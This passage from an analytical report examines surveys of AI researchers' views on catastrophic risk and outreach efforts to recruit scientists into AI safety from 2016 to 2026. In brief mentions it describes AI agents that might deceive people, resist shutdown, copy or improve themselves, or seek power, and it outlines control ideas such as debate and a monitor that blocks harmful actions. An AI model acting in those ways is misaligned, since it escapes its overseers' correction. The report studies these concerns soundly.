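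The cases are also a biased sample, because they come from people whose changes of mind, or refusals to change, made news. Even so, they are strong evidence that arguments alone were not enough, since arguments left Bengio's work unchanged and Aaronson uninvolved for years. They also suggest that advances alone were not enough, because LeCun, Frosst and Poggio saw the same progress and did not change their minds. Colleagues seem to have done more to help people speak out than to change what they believed. The explanation that fits these cases best is that advances made an argument urgent for people who already accepted it, though Hinton may have reached his half of the argument without help from the persuaders.

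If Hinton did reach his view by himself, outreach doesn't deserve much credit for when Bengio became alarmed, because the two men spoke out within two months of each other. It deserves more credit for what Bengio found when he started reading. He needed only a few months to learn that nobody knew how to control a superhuman AI, because other people had already spent more than a decade trying to work out how.

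## What surveys show about AI researchers as a whole, 2016 to 2026

Bengio and Hinton are a poor guide to their colleagues' views, because reporters interviewed them for having changed their minds. Surveys reach thousands of researchers whom reporters haven't interviewed. The longest-running is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), led by Katja Grace at AI Impacts, a project that received one of the smaller Musk-funded grants. She ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with mostly the same wording. The 2022 wave closed on 3 August, almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The first two waves therefore cover years of outreach through conferences, grants and workshops, and the third shows what researchers thought after ChatGPT and GPT-4.

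### How ESPAI works

Grace's team emails people who have recently published at leading AI conferences, and does not mention risk. In 2023 the team described the subject as "the future of AI progress", found 20,066 addresses, offered $50 for taking part, sent several reminders and received 2,778 responses. The 2016 and 2022 surveys covered two conferences and the 2023 survey covered six venues, but in 2023 respondents from the original two held much the same views as the others.

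Each respondent gets a random selection of the questions. Those about dates concern "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents give three pairs of a year and a probability, and the team fits a curve $F_i(t)$ to each person's answers. The headline forecast is the year $t$ in which the average curve reaches one half:

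$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t) = 0.5$$

For another question, respondents assume that such machines will exist at some point and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compared the first three waves.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
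|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Want society to prioritise safety research more | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Even chance of machines better at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Even chance of machines able to do every job | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

In October 2025 Grace still described the 2024 survey's results as coming soon. By August 2026 the project's home page carried AI Impacts' headline *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, followed by the words "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". No earlier wave had 1,580 respondents, so these are presumably the 2024 results, and the wording suggests that researchers' forecasts moved earlier again.

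### Support for safety research rose first, and forecasts moved later

Between 2016 and 2023, the share of researchers who wanted more priority for safety research rose by 21 percentage points, 19 of them before ChatGPT's release. Most of the change in forecasts came later. The date by which researchers expected machines to be better than humans at every task moved 14 years earlier, with 13 of those years coming between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

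The samples for the question about safety research were fairly small, at 167 people in 2016, 263 in 2022 and 1,329 in 2023. If they were random samples, the standard error of a change between two waves is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

where $p$ is the share who wanted more and $n$ the number who answered. This gives a 95% range of about 10 to 28 points for the rise before ChatGPT, and of −4 to +8 points for the change after it. The early rise is too large to be chance. The later change may have been nothing at all.

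Opinion probably shifted somewhat after 2022 despite the flat result, because respondents say whether safety research should get more priority than it currently does. Safety research had grown a great deal since 2016, so a researcher who gave the same answer again was asking for a higher level than before. The question also defines safety research broadly, with examples that include making algorithms easier to interpret and policy research on sharing AI's benefits, as well as work on existential risk. Someone worried only about unreliable medical software could therefore ask for more of it.

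Grace's team also summarised Stuart Russell's argument that a very capable AI will follow people's instructions literally even when they meant something else. In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. Respondents in 2022 gave similar answers, and rated the problem as more important, more urgent and harder than respondents had in 2016.

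### Why an earlier date did not mean a higher risk

Researchers moved their forecast for human-level AI 13 years earlier without becoming more worried about it, which seems odd. The mean chance they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%.

The wording of the question about outcomes is part of the explanation. Respondents assume that the machines will exist, so their answers don't reflect how soon they expect them. In the formula for Bengio's change of mind, concern was roughly $a \times s$, where $a$ is the chance that people could not control a superhuman AI and $s$ is the chance that it would arrive soon enough to matter. The question about outcomes measures something like $a$, and the question about dates measures something like $s$. ChatGPT evidently raised $s$ for a great many researchers but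 did little to $a$. Bengio's $a$ had risen because he read Russell's book, which most of his colleagues had probably not read.

The fall in the mean may not be a real change of opinion either. On a separate question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", the mean answer was 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023, and the median was 5% both times (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, preprint of the paper).

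It is also unclear whether outreach produced the 5%. The 2016 wave came after Bostrom's book, the San Juan conference and Musk's grants, so it doesn't measure opinion before outreach. The closest measure is Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013, in which respondents from a group of most-cited authors gave existential catastrophe a mean probability of 8%, very close to ESPAI's 9% a decade later. The comparison is rough, since most of that group did not reply and the questions differed, but it suggests that many researchers already took the danger somewhat seriously before outreach.

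Small changes in these numbers are weak evidence of a change in opinion. Grace and colleagues cite a similar survey of 524 researchers in 2019 in which the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was only 2%. Differences between the surveys are a more likely explanation for that low figure than concern falling by more than half in three years and then returning to exactly its earlier level.

### Agreement without familiarity

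ESPAI can't show how many researchers know the arguments that outreach was supposed to spread. Severin Field tested this directly in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied. Of these, 78% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but according to the paper's abstract only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence". This is the technical name for the idea behind Bostrom's case and Gates's memo story, that AI systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on.

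The 21% figure is hard to reconcile with Field's table, in which 63% of respondents had either never heard of instrumental convergence or only heard of it. The other 37% knew at least a little about it, so at least 37% must have heard of it.

Even 37% is low for an idea so central to the field, but some respondents may have held the idea without knowing its name. Of the same respondents, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control. It was also not unusual for respondents to be unfamiliar with a technical term. About two in five knew nothing about Markov random fields, a standard tool in machine learning, or knew only the name.

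The 78% needs as much caution. It is easy to agree that somebody should be concerned, and 43% of respondents also agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Since the two shares add up to more than 100%, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. Another 42% agreed that human-level AI was too far away to be worth worrying about. (Field's definition was AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists.)

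Field found that the least concerned people were the least familiar with safety concepts, and concluded that advocates should begin by explaining the concepts. That may be good advice, but the correlation doesn't establish it, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came from Field's own fellowship in Cambridge, and they were naturally both worried and familiar with the concepts.

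Awareness of AI alignment does seem to have spread. In early 2022, 41% of the researchers Gates interviewed had heard of it. In Field's later survey, 70% of the academics knew at least a little about the alignment problem. Both samples were small and Field's was not random, but the difference is large, and the publicity around ChatGPT is an obvious explanation.

### One main worry

A team at University College London reached a seemingly opposite conclusion to ESPAI's. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 4,260 people who had posted AI papers online. The paper dates from March 2026, but the team ran the survey in June and July 2024 and first released results in 2025, so the answers reflect opinion about a year and a half after ChatGPT's release. The main question was open-ended and asked, "What one thing most worries you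 about AI?"

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues use the last figure to argue that AI safety focuses too much on speculative, long-term dangers. But in the 2023 ESPAI, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

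Both figures can be right about the same people. Suppose every AI researcher thought there was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction, and was certain that it would fill the internet with lies. ESPAI would report a median of 5%, but the London team might find no one who named extinction as their main worry. ESPAI asks how likely researchers think a particular event is, while the London team's open question, with room for one answer, records what is uppermost in their minds.

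The results of the two surveys agree where they overlap. Grace's team also asked how much concern eleven problems deserved over the next thirty years. False information ranked highest, with 86% of respondents calling it a substantial or extreme concern. In the London survey, the harms that researchers most often chose from a list were false information, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

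Each format also has its own bias. A closed question suggests an answer. Someone with no opinion about humanity's long-run future might split 100% evenly among ESPAI's five outcomes, and so give 20% to the extremely bad one without ever having worried about it. An open question misses views that people hold but seldom think about, and its results depend on how the researchers sort the answers. The London team put "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" under safety, for example, though most readers would call it a worry about losing control of AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly human-level AI.) The team had separate categories for existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, general fears about safety, and human disempowerment, which together come to as much as 12%, more than any single worry in the table. So "3%" is the lowest of several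 defensible figures, though the ranking would not change much, because malicious use and misuse would also make a much larger category if combined.

O'Donovan and colleagues also found that 51% of researchers agreed that AGI was inevitable. Of those who agreed, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Gates had likewise found that people were rarely concerned unless they expected general AI to arrive. Still, a decade of outreach had not made losing control of AI the main worry of ordinary researchers, though it may have persuaded a few famous ones.

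### Whom the surveys missed

The London team and Grace have criticised each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that Grace's team treats AI researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for the probability of extinction excludes other ways of thinking about risk. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn largely finances, paid for ESPAI, so some funders of outreach also funded the main measure of its results.

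Grace replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) that money for such surveys was easy to find, so her team had little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to paying respondents to reduce bias. She also contrasted ESPAI's 15% response rate with about 4% for the London survey, which did not pay respondents. O'Donovan and colleagues give their own rate as 7.6%.

These three percentages measure different things. The 7.6% includes everyone who started the London survey, while the 4% includes only the people whose answers the team analysed. ESPAI's 15% includes everyone who answered at least one question, and leaves out email addresses that didn't work. Dividing the number of people who finished by the number of addresses gives about 13% for ESPAI and about 5% for the London survey. ESPAI's rate is still higher, but most of the people invited to either survey didn't finish it.

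It matters more whether the people who did not take part think differently from those who did. Thomas Dietterich, the former AAAI president who had held one of Musk's grants, refused to take part in ESPAI because he thought many of its questions were written from the viewpoint of people worried about existential risk. If many sceptics did the same, the survey would overstate researchers' concern.

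Grace accepted that some people stay away for such reasons but thought they were few, perhaps 10% of those who don't respond. It is possible to work out how many it would take to change the result. In 2023 about 42% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome less than 5%. Of every 100 people invited, 85 did not respond. Suppose that $x$ of them refused out of scepticism and would all have answered below 5%, while the others resemble the respondents. The median stays at 5% as long as

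$$x + 0.42\,(100 - x) < 50$$

which means that $x$ must be below about 14, or 16% of the people who didn't respond. Grace's guess of 10% is within that limit, though not by a wide margin. In 2024 her team let people say why they had declined, and two of the 12 who answered gave reasons of this kind. One of the reasons was that long-term risks draw attention away from present problems, and the other was that such surveys encourage people to slow AI down. Two out of 12 is about 17%, slightly above the 16% limit, but twelve people out of tens of thousands can't settle the matter.

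Grace has stronger evidence that the 5% did not come from enthusiasts for AI safety. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among people who had at most discussed the subject a few times, the median chance of extinction or something similar was also 5%. Few sceptics could have quit when they reached the alarming questions, since 95% of the people who began the 2023 survey finished it. The best-known bias in the sample may even make the estimates too low, because people who had studied in Asia responded less often and gave higher probabilities of disaster.

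The numbers may not mean what they appear to mean, because answers varied with how the question was asked. In 2023, respondents asked about the chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or similar disempowerment gave a median of 5%. Others, asked about the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause it, gave a median of 10%, although this is only one way for the first event to happen and so can't be more likely. Forecasts of when machines would be better than people at every task also depended on the question. Respondents who gave a year for each probability expected this in 17 years, while those who gave a probability for each year expected it in 34. That gap was wider than the 13-year shift after ChatGPT, though both groups gave earlier dates than the combined forecast of 2022.

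*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. These effects distort comparisons over time less, because a bias that stays the same from wave to wave cancels out. So ESPAI is better evidence of how opinion changed than of how likely a catastrophe is.

### What the timing can and cannot show

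Support for safety research barely changed between the 2022 and 2023 waves, and the typical researcher thought disaster no more likely than before. Between the two waves, OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4, thousands of people had signed open letters, and Hinton and Bengio had warned of human extinction. No earlier year had seen as much AI progress or as much publicity about its dangers. If a sudden advance in AI were enough to make researchers want more safety work, support should have risen in 2023. Most of those who wanted more safety research that year would probably have said the same in the summer of 2022.

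The rise between 2016 and 2022 fits the outreach explanation better. Forecasts barely changed over that period, so researchers did not start to favour safety work because they suddenly thought human-level AI was near. But much happened in those six years besides the Asilomar conference and Russell's book. AI systems improved steadily, OpenAI announced GPT-3, and newspapers reported on biased algorithms and faked videos. Research on many of those problems would count as safety research under ESPAI's definition. A researcher who had never heard of Bostrom could have come to support such research after reading about a biased hiring program.

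The timing could also make outreach look weaker than it was. If the San Juan conference and its open letter had changed some researchers' minds by 2016, those researchers are already counted in the 49% from which the later rise begins. No earlier survey included the same question.

Many of the later respondents were also newcomers. In 2023 the typical respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years, so about half had started in 2018 or later. The share who wanted more safety research could therefore have risen without anyone changing their mind. If half of the 2022 respondents were newcomers, and 49% of the other half still wanted more, then 87% of the newcomers would have had to want more for the total to reach 68%. That is high enough to suggest that some of the established researchers changed their minds too, but newcomers may well account for much of the rise.

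If so, it is still unclear whether outreach or advances in AI deserve the credit. Students who entered the field after 2016 found workshops on AI safety, papers such as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and a few professors working on the subject, as the persuaders had hoped. They also encountered stronger AI early in their careers than their supervisors had. Seniority made little difference to how likely ESPAI respondents thought an extremely bad outcome was, so the survey offers little support for the idea that senior researchers became concerned before others did.

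Opinion may have moved further since then. In 2023, 35% of ESPAI respondents said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The two surveys' questions are too different to measure a trend, but a majority for slowing down would have been surprising in 2023. By 2026 AI was much stronger and many more eminent scientists were warning of its dangers, so any such change would be as hard to attribute to outreach or to AI's advance as the earlier ones.

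A better test would follow the same researchers for years and record who had approached them. ESPAI draws a new sample for each wave, so it can't show whether any individual changed their mind. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a panel designed to follow experts over time, but it published its results in 2025, long after most researchers had heard both the warnings and the news about ChatGPT.

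## Outreach since 2023, when eminent scientists began to recruit others

For years, advocates of AI safety had wanted scientists like Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to listen to them. In the spring of 2023, both men began to argue for AI safety themselves, and professors no longer risked much by voicing their worries in public. But Gates and Hobbhahn had already met many academics who accepted the argument and then returned to their usual work. Organisers now had to find these researchers a safety problem to work on and the funding to do it. They also wanted scientists who agreed about the danger to agree about what to do.

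### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a 22-word statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signers. They included Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and over 100 professors of AI. David Krueger, who had argued with Bengio by email in 2015, first suggested making the statement a single sentence.

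Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Fortune (2023) that a longer text can obscure its main message and that "people might object to small details". He also told Government Technology that he had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions". The open letter of that March had proposed one intervention, a pause. More than 1,000 people signed it, according to Goudarzi (2023), but people who feared AI and disliked the pause could not sign without endorsing it.

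A rough model shows how much a long text can cost. If a statement makes $k$ separate claims, and readers accept each one with probability $q$ independently of the others, the share who can sign is

$$q^k$$

If each claim independently has a 90% chance of suiting a reader, a statement with one claim suits 90% of readers and a statement with ten suits 35%. Real objections overlap, so a long letter loses fewer people than that. The 2015 letter and the Asilomar principles had kept their signers by being vague. Hendrycks could make an alarming claim and still keep signers because it was the only claim in his statement.

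According to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*, the statement was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. Someone hoping to end pluralistic ignorance would want such public disclosures. Signing the statement also revealed more about the signer than signing the 2015 letter had.

The statement still did not commit its signers to anything. They might have wanted anything from a larger research budget to a ban on superhuman AI, and Altman and Hassabis went on building stronger systems. Some newspapers suspected that the companies wanted publicity, or rules that would hurt smaller rivals. Neither LeCun nor anyone else at Meta signed.

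### Workshops, dialogues and a conference

The organisers of the main meetings since then have mostly invited people who already took the danger seriously, or were close to doing so.

| Meetings | When and where | Who came | What they produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Workshops | New Orleans 2023, Vienna and Santa Cruz 2024, and others since | 130 to 160 researchers at each of these three | Talks, contacts and collaborations |
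| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Near Oxford 2023, Beijing and Venice 2024, Shanghai 2025 | Small groups of senior Chinese and Western scientists | Joint statements to governments and companies |
| Singapore Conference on AI | April 2025 | More than 100 people from 11 countries | A shared list of research priorities |

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, runs the Alignment Workshops. Its co-founder Adam Gleave did his doctorate under Stuart Russell at Berkeley, and is an example of the students an eminent ally can bring into a field. FAR.AI has held several of the workshops just before a big machine learning conference in the same city, so that a busy professor can attend by adding a day to a trip. Guests at Asilomar had to give up most of a week.

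The talks are about research. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, for example, Bengio (2025) told a FAR.AI audience in April 2025 that AI agents might deceive people and resist being switched off. He then proposed building "Scientist AI", which would try to understand the world without having goals in it. Such a system could estimate how likely an agent's next action was to cause harm, and block the action if the estimate was too high. Critics reply that his approach may arrive too late to matter. Even so, a listener who shared Bengio's fears could work on how to get honest estimates from a neural network, whereas the extinction statement gave signers nothing to work on.

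Bengio and Russell convened the first of the International Dialogues in October 2023 with Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The group asked AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. In March 2024, participants met in Beijing and agreed on five "red lines": no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval and help, seek power unduly, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks by itself, or deceive its makers. Hinton travelled to Shanghai for the 2025 meeting.

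These people were already persuaded. They added evidence that the worry was not confined to California and Oxford, and a Chinese official is more likely to listen to Yao than to Bostrom. But they agreed partly because the statement was carefully worded. The first red line permits self-improvement that people approve, so a company racing to automate its own research can say it has not crossed the line.

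The Singapore government hosted the 2025 conference, and Bengio, Russell and Max Tegmark helped to plan it. Participants came from leading American companies and from universities in China and the West. They sorted research into assessing a system's risks, building systems that people can trust, and keeping control of systems already in use. They also identified work that rivals could safely share, because every company gains if nobody's AI escapes control. Control of very capable systems had come near the end of the 2015 statement of priorities, after unemployment and liability for car crashes, but it was one of the three main headings in the Singapore list. That list came with no budget, however, and was broad enough to cover most participants' existing work.

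### Paying established academics

The UK's AI Security Institute went further and offered money. Its Alignment Project opened in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and charities, and offered £50,000 to £1 million per project. Most of Musk's grants ten years earlier had been too small to change a laboratory's direction.

The institute wanted people from outside AI safety, including complexity theorists, cryptographers, economists and cognitive scientists, and it tried to describe alignment in their terms. One alignment problem is how a person can supervise a system that knows far more than they do. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. They showed that, in an idealised model with perfect debaters, a judge with limited time could settle much harder questions by judging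 a debate than by checking a single answer. Since the 1980s, complexity theorists have studied how a weak verifier can test a powerful prover, so they could work on the problem with skills they already had. Irving later became the institute's chief scientist.

More than 800 applications arrived. In February 2026 the institute announced its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. By then, OpenAI and others had raised the fund to £27 million. The projects ranged from mathematical theory to experiments on language models. This is the most serious attempt so far to use grants to move researchers into AI safety, but it has the old weakness that academics will describe their existing work in whatever words a funder likes.

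The institute's grants also make it possible to measure their effect on researchers' work, which could only be guessed at in earlier efforts. The institute knows which applicants narrowly won or missed a grant. The two groups should have been about equally interested in alignment and equally good at research, so if the narrow winners publish much more safety work in 2029 than the narrow losers, the money probably caused the difference.

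### Bengio writes to his former students

By autumn 2026, eminent scientists were asking for regulation as well as research. Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, reported on an October letter that also asked for AI security breaches to be made public. A few days earlier, Bengio had made a more personal request in *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), addressed to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work".

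Bengio began by admitting that he had once minimised warnings about AI's dangers himself. He then told staff at the leading companies that safety work there was not slowing a dangerous race enough, and sometimes conflicted with releasing the next model. He had just briefed the UN Security Council, where Altman and Amodei, who headed two of those companies, gave speeches much like his. Bengio thought they had still not done enough about the danger they now described in public.

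Bengio's readers differed from the people Tallinn had approached. Many already thought that AI could kill everyone, and had joined an AI company to make that less likely. Bengio quoted Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September, on colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and stayed quiet. A new argument about superintelligence would not persuade such people, but a former teacher who had changed course himself might.

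Bengio conceded that staff inside the companies have far more information and resources than the public. He was also recruiting for LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit he had founded in 2025, which is trying to build the kind of AI he described to FAR.AI's audience. He wrote that it lacked time "and people like you". His interest in the outcome doesn't make him wrong, but it is a reason to treat his argument with some caution.

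Tallinn had defended his investments by saying that they displaced money from investors who didn't care about safety, and safety staff can defend their jobs in the same way. If a careful researcher leaves for LawZero, the company may hire a careless one instead. If it can't find anyone, its safety team shrinks, and it may release the model anyway. A resignation does the most good when it changes what people outside the company do, as Coxon's seems to have done. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk in the days after he announced his resignation, helped along by chief executives who called for a slowdown.

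The best-documented departures came before Bengio's appeal. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) blamed competition for pushing every leading company to spend too little on safety. He had reached Bengio's conclusion before the appeal, so even if many people resigned after October, that would not prove that the appeal caused them to leave.

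### A statement against one company

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself, "yet races to build it first", and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the center charged that Anthropic had presented self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, dropped its promise to pause on its own if necessary, and lobbied to weaken safety bills.

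The organisers singled out Anthropic because they thought it alone used a reputation for safety to attract investors and employees. If they are right, the statement is a form of outreach to researchers, since it could dissuade worried graduates from joining Anthropic as a way to help. An awkward side effect is that other companies may say less about AI's dangers, since a company that had never warned anybody could not be accused of ignoring its own warnings.

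People who agree that AI is dangerous evidently still disagree about what to do about it. Tegmark and Huw Price signed this statement, although Tallinn, who had co-founded an institute with each of them, led an early investment round in Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute, whose 2015 letter had been mild, publicised the statement under the headline *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had helped that institute choose its first grants.

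Thomas Dietterich's signature is the most surprising. In 2015 he complained about alarming news reports, and he later refused to take part in ESPAI because he disliked its slant. He may have signed because he has become more worried, but the statement also objects to Anthropic's power and marketing, and people who think AI should be built as fast as possible also signed it. Hendrycks said members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

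Few of the early signers were AI researchers. Of the 92 people named on the statement's website when it appeared, about ten were professors who work on AI, and several of those, such as Krueger and Roman Yampolskiy, had worked on AI safety for years. Roughly as many were mathematicians, including three Fields medalists. Bengio, Hinton and Russell were not on the list.

Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, counted about 430 signatures on the statement by the evening of 19 November. Five days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, reported more than 1,000. The share sale still raised more than $81 billion, a record. The statement's effect on where researchers choose to work will take longer to appear.

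### Students, professors or a few exceptional thinkers

While eminent scientists tried to persuade their colleagues, funders of outreach were arguing about whether such colleagues were the right audience. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, sets out one side. Her team, which gave away more than $150 million in 2025, helps to fund FAR.AI's events but spends much of its money on younger people, through university groups, fellowships and courses.

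Her main argument is that someone who spends only a little time persuading an equally talented friend to devote a career to AI safety nearly doubles their own lifetime's effect. As evidence that this often works, she uses the survey that 80,000 Hours also cites, in which 329 people who worked on global risks, or were likely to, named the four biggest influences on their careers.

| Influence | Share who named it (2023) |
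|---|---|
| A university group | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 4% |

The most common answers did not include any AI professor, open letter or meeting for senior researchers. That counts against the idea that young people entered the field by following famous scientists. But the survey mostly covers 2020 to 2022, before Hinton and Bengio spoke out. A professor's influence may also be indirect. For example, a student who names a university group may have found it easier to join because Russell had made the subject respectable. Bergal also warns that her team found some respondents through the programmes it was evaluating.

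Some of the people she interviewed tried to say what would have happened otherwise. Catherine Brewer, who now works at Coefficient Giving, thought that friends at Oxford had made her take AI safety seriously about six months sooner. Marius Hobbhahn said someone handed him Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university. He also said that his company, Apollo Research, would not exist without MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers.

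Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, has lost interest in recruiting large numbers of people and hoping that something good comes of it. He thinks a very small number of people do most of the useful thinking. In his view, they rarely include people who need a softened message or need to see respectable people go first. Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, agreed, as did another participant in their discussion, who said that none of the people whose work he most admired had needed outreach to bring them in.

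This directly challenges the method of San Juan and Asilomar, and the record partly supports it. Bengio signed a mild letter in 2015 and mild principles in 2017 without changing his work. But the fact that the early thinkers needed no softened messages is weaker evidence than it looks. Before 2015 hardly anyone offered softened messages or respectable company, so people who needed them could not have joined. Ngo says that he needed a lot of social proof himself, though he credits his later progress to unusually lucky company. One reader pointed out that about a dozen people who attended the same college within a few years of each other now work in AI safety, which suggests that many early entrants also followed their friends. Another replied that exceptional people are hard to spot in advance, so it takes less effort to spread a clear account of the problem widely and let them find it.

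Ngo and Pace are also judging recruits by how well they think about alignment. A famous professor with ordinary ideas about alignment can still supervise students, review papers and persuade a minister. This work matters more now that so many young people want to enter the field. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, applications to MATS grew about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is almost as low as Harvard's. If the field is turning away most applicants, a senior researcher who can train five of them adds much more than another interested student.

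### A field outside the universities

Transformer gives another reason to recruit established academics. Much safety research is now done in AI companies and in nonprofits that share a few funders, and researchers often publish on forums that outsiders don't read. Speed is an understandable reason for this. Hobbhahn says that even the fastest conferences take three months to publish a paper, and that three months in this work is like three years elsewhere. But their readers tend to be friends who share their assumptions. Some critics compare studies of scheming AI to research fifty years ago, when scientists who hoped that apes could learn language saw more evidence of it than there was.

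Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared academics' old suspicion of AI safety to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Krueger, who has spent years trying to connect academics with safety researchers, found that safety researchers outside universities said they avoided academic conferences because they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write the papers, and were too busy. The Transformer article can't be dismissed as an attack by a rival, because Transformer gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, which also funds much of the ecosystem the article criticises.

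If these critics are right, the field needs eminent researchers partly because they would disagree with it. The meetings since 2023 were poorly suited to this, because they mostly gathered people who were already sympathetic. The Alignment Project's complexity theorists and economists are more promising, because they owe their reputations to colleagues outside AI safety.

### Who has changed their work?

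Organisers count guests and signatures because these are easy to count. An Alignment Workshop's guest list doesn't show what the guests were working on a year later. Many of the most active guests, such as Krueger, were also working on safety long before FAR.AI existed.

The signs are better in ordinary university departments. Saphra told Transformer that safety had become a "super, super hot topic" and that academia was "not hurting for students". In 2024 she and Sarah Wiegreffe described how language researchers had started to work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a neural network. AI safety funders had made the subject popular. Saphra and Wiegreffe explained the change by saying that students needed advisers, funders needed people to give grants to, and "There is free pizza." This is redirection, but fear of extinction had little to do with it.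 No eminent scientist led the way, since the professors were following their students. It is also unclear how much the change helps with alignment, because some researchers, including Hendrycks, think the field has paid too much attention to interpretability.

Among the most eminent researchers, Bengio remains the clearest case of someone taking up AI safety. He gave up the research that made him famous, and his nonprofit, LawZero, has since attracted more than $200 million from the governments of Canada and Germany. He did not come to safety through a workshop or grant, but he now wonders whether the world would be better off if he and his colleagues had listened to the people who warned them much earlier.
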